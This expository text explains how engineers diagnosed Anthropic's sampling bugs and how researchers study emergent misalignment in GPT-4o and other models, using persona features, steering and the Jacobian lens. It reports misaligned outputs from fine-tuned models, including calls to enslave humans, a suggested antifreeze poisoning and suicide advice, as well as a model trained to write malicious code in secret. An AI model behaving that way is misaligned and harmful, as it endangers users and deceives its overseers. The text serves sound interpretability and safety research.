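The bug was hard to catch because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Approximate top-k failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools.

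The other two bugs made diagnosis even harder. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited how closely engineers could examine the conversations that had gone wrong.

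The platforms did provide a clue, because the sampling bug did not affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's services. A fault in the weights would have appeared on every platform, so a fault found only on Anthropic's own service pointed to the software or chips there. But the routing error also affected Amazon's and Google's services, at very low rates, which made the clue hard to use while engineers still thought they might be looking for one cause.

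A small test program reproduced the fault, with approximate top-k returning wrong results on a TPU while the same code gave correct results on a CPU. The engineers sent the program to the compiler team. They also found that an exact search for the most likely tokens no longer slowed the software as much as it once had, so they switched to it and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision.

They could safely make this exchange because they knew why the approximation was there. The table gives the reasons for several parts of the sampling system.

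| Level | Part of the system | Why it was there |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised function | Choosing only among the likeliest tokens | To keep out nonsense |
| Physical function | Approximate top-k | It was much faster than an exact search |
| Physical function | The compiler's conversion to 32 bits | The processor works natively in 32 bits, so this saves time |
| Physical form | Each model's division among tens of chips or more | The models are too large for one chip |

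The only reason to use approximate top-k was speed, and exact search performs the same function. There was also a good reason for the compiler's conversion, so the engineers came to regard the December problem as the expected result of a compiler setting rather than a bug.

The workaround shows the risk of relying on a part's intended purpose. It was meant to stop a token from disappearing at a temperature of zero, and once the engineers had fixed the mismatch, they saw no reason to keep it. It also masked a bug, though nobody had intended it to. Means-ends links record what a part is for, so an engineer who followed them would also have removed the workaround.

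### What the evaluations covered

Before a change reaches all users, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also spot-check the change and release it to a small group first. Benchmarks and safety evaluations test functional purpose, meaning whether the answers are good and stay within limits. Performance measurements mostly concern time and computation budgets, which belong to the level of abstract function. The fault was in sampling, which none of these checks tests separately.

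Testing whole answers can hide a fault in one function. Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer need not change the final result. Random variation can also hide small faults. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the score varies by about 1.3 percentage points from one run to another. A bug that ruined 0.8% of answers, the share of requests the routing error first affected, would lower the score by only about 0.6 points.

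Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the software, and has added a test for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, where they could catch a routing error. Sampling could be tested more directly by checking the sum, which was 0.40 instead of 0.99 in the example. But this bug appeared or disappeared depending on the operations around it, so adding code for the test might have made it disappear.

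### Models trained on insecure code

Emergent misalignment is a fault in learned behaviour in which a model trained on a narrow, flawed task misbehaves in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI found the effect by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training them a little further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with code that contained a security weakness. The data contained no label or comment identifying the code as insecure.

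The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o about other topics. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about a husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. After the same training, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave misaligned answers less often, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the researchers asked for code. Models from outside OpenAI also showed the effect.

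The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so it had not just lost its ability to refuse. Betley and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests.

Insecure code does not always have this effect, either. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the same phenomenon, notes that Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The damage seems to come from giving insecure code to someone who has not asked for it. An engineer who inspected only the code in the training data would therefore miss what made the data harmful.

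### Looking for the cause inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with other kinds of bad advice and then searched for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, from health and law to car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

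The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any examples. Because a reward carries very little information, they concluded that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains something corresponding to it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as one with a "bad boy persona".

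To look for that something, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible internal states, and often to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm. The search had four steps:

1. They gave the original and the fine-tuned models the same 44 prompts and measured how much more active each of 2.1 million features had become.
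2. They selected about 1,000 features with large increases.
3. They strengthened each of these features in the original model and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

Researchers call the third step steering. They replace the internal state h with

h + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α weakens the feature. This makes steering a test of cause and effect, because a feature that merely accompanied the misbehaviour would not produce it when strengthened.

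The most effective feature was active in speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many kinds of character during pre-training because doing so helped it predict text. Some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice. Making such a character more active therefore reduces the error on examples of bad advice, but it also brings in the rest of the character's behaviour.

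The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in this study. It also gave an early warning, because the feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only at higher proportions, with mild misalignment by 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

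Repairing the model took little training. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and retrained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. (That makes 140 examples, though the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Retraining on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully removing the narrow fault that started it.

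### Later checks on the explanation

The toxic persona explains only part of the fault. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines features that became less active after fine-tuning. Strengthening some of these realigned the misaligned models, but weakening many of them in the original model did little to misalign it. Losing such a feature may therefore contribute to the fault without being enough to cause it on its own.

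Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, after which 17% to 35% of its answers were misaligned. They then ranked the features by how much more active they had become, read descriptions of the top 200 or so, and chose about 30 per model that looked relevant.

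In Gemma 3, steering with one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. But only 25 of the 126 features tested across the four models had a clear effect. How much a feature had changed did not predict how strongly it could steer the model, and the features that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at correcting it.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for the texts that most activated these features. They found stories about villains and domination, as the persona explanation predicts, but fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably make a model misaligned. In the model with the largest effect, 4.6% of answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent. When another model rewrote the same content as questions and answers, fine-tuning on it produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with less than 10% incoherent.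 Either the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text must matter, but the experiment does not show which.

### Where the reasons stop

The people who chose approximate top-k for Claude's software can explain why they did, but nobody chose the individual weights in GPT-4o. Training set each weight to whatever reduced the error or raised the reward, and that is the only reason any weight has its value. The reasons that run down the hierarchy from the purpose therefore stop at the training objective. Engineers can still trace causes up from the weights, because they know every multiplication the model performs. But no design document lists which groups of weights perform which function, so researchers have to discover this middle level themselves.

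It also becomes harder to say what has gone wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen argued that a fault breaks at least one of the constraints that hold in a working system. When researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, the optimiser reduced the error on the examples as it should, and nothing suggests that a chip or a line of code failed. The only constraint that broke was the top-level one, that the model should help people and not harm them. Nobody has written it in a form that software can check exactly.

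Rasmussen recognised part of this difficulty in 1979, when he wrote that systems which learn are better modelled by their purposes. He cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had described such "intentional" models using the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent can predict the computer's moves better by assuming that it is trying to win and will choose a good move than by studying its circuits or its program.

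Rasmussen's method works for chess because everybody knows the purpose, which is to win. The 6,000 examples of insecure code are compatible with several purposes: writing unsafe code, harming the user, or continuing a text as a careless or malicious character would. These purposes lead to different answers when somebody says they are bored. The developers know what purpose they intended, but the method requires knowing what purpose the model acquired, and that is in doubt.

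The results do not fit any single purpose well either. Assuming that the fine-tuned GPT-4o was trying to help would have been wrong for about 20% of its answers to the selected questions, but assuming that it was out to cause harm would have been wrong for roughly 80%. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the models were "not coherent", because the same model gives some good answers and some malicious ones. Describing a model's purposes cannot explain when each kind appears without some account of the machinery.

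### Reading the middle level

Interpretability research tries to supply that account by working out what a trained model's internal activity represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Anthropic, presents a technique that translates a model's internal state into a list of words.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer changes the internal state a little. After the last layer, the software converts the state into probabilities for the next token. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the state at an earlier layer would affect the final state, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

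J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h_layer is the state at the earlier layer and h_final is the state after the last one. Multiplying an earlier state by J and converting the result into token scores gives the words that this state tends, on average, to make the model produce. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of derivatives.

In one test, researchers told the model Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, and its output showed no sign of the calculation. But the lens showed the steps in the right order, with words such as "arithmetic" at the earlier layers it could read, "nine" at later ones and "seven" later still.

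Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these words describe causes of the model's output. They told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

They repeated this kind of test with many concepts, dividing the model's representation of each into the part the lens can read, which they call the J-space, and the rest. The readable part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the representation, yet swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

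The method has also picked up signs of deliberately planted faults. In a model that researchers trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". This case is close to the insecure code experiment, and an engineer would want this kind of information when the finished code looks normal.

But the J-space covers only part of what goes on in a model. It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the internal state at any layer, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly meaningless. In its basic form, the lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

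Something that accounts for a small share of the variation can still have a large effect on behaviour, just as a thermostat uses little of a building's electricity but controls its temperature. When the J-space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluent text but struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts. A fault in one of those automatic processes might never appear in the J-space.

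### Physiology without a designer

Physiology is the best argument that functions discovered afterwards can be as useful as designed ones. Nobody designed the heart, but William Harvey worked out in the 17th century that it pumps blood around the body, and doctors now use that knowledge to diagnose illness. Rasmussen put physiology in the middle of his set of levels for describing people. Researchers can presumably discover functions in a neural network too, since they can read and change every weight, which gives them more access than physiologists have to a patient's body.

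Some evidence supports this view. Vetter and colleagues produced almost no coherent misalignment when they steered three of their models with features picked at random from those that had changed most. They produced much more with features chosen for their meaning. Knowing what a feature seemed to represent therefore helped them find a cause, as knowing what a power supply does helps someone repair a television.

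Doctors also need to know what is normal, and for the heart they learn this from measurements of many healthy people. Wang and colleagues used the original GPT-4o as their healthy case and looked for differences from it. This meant they did not have to specify what every feature should do, but the comparison works only if the original is healthy. They found that one internal version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Comparing a later model with that version would not reveal a fault that both had.

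The opposing view is that these descriptions are still too incomplete for diagnosis. A technician narrows a search by ruling out working functions as well as by finding a broken one. If the Jacobian lens shows "trick", an engineer has good reason to investigate, but if it doesn't, the fault may lie in the large part of the model's activity that the lens does not capture. Physiologists also know how the organs depend on one another, so they can work out why a failing heart makes the lungs fill with fluid. Wang and colleagues found features that affect behaviour but say they understand little about how those features interact. In Rasmussen's terms, they have identified parts of the middle level but few of the links.

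Their study was also an easy case, as they acknowledge. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, had prompts that brought it out, and compared models separated by a short period of training. An engineer facing an unanticipated fault would have none of these advantages.

Wang and colleagues tried to get closer to that situation by ignoring the 44 prompts and ranking the features only by how they changed on the training examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100 of 2.1 million. Somebody who read descriptions of those 100 features might have become suspicious before the model gave any malicious answers. But the researchers had used steering to find out which of the 100 mattered, and steering requires knowing what kind of misbehaviour to look for.
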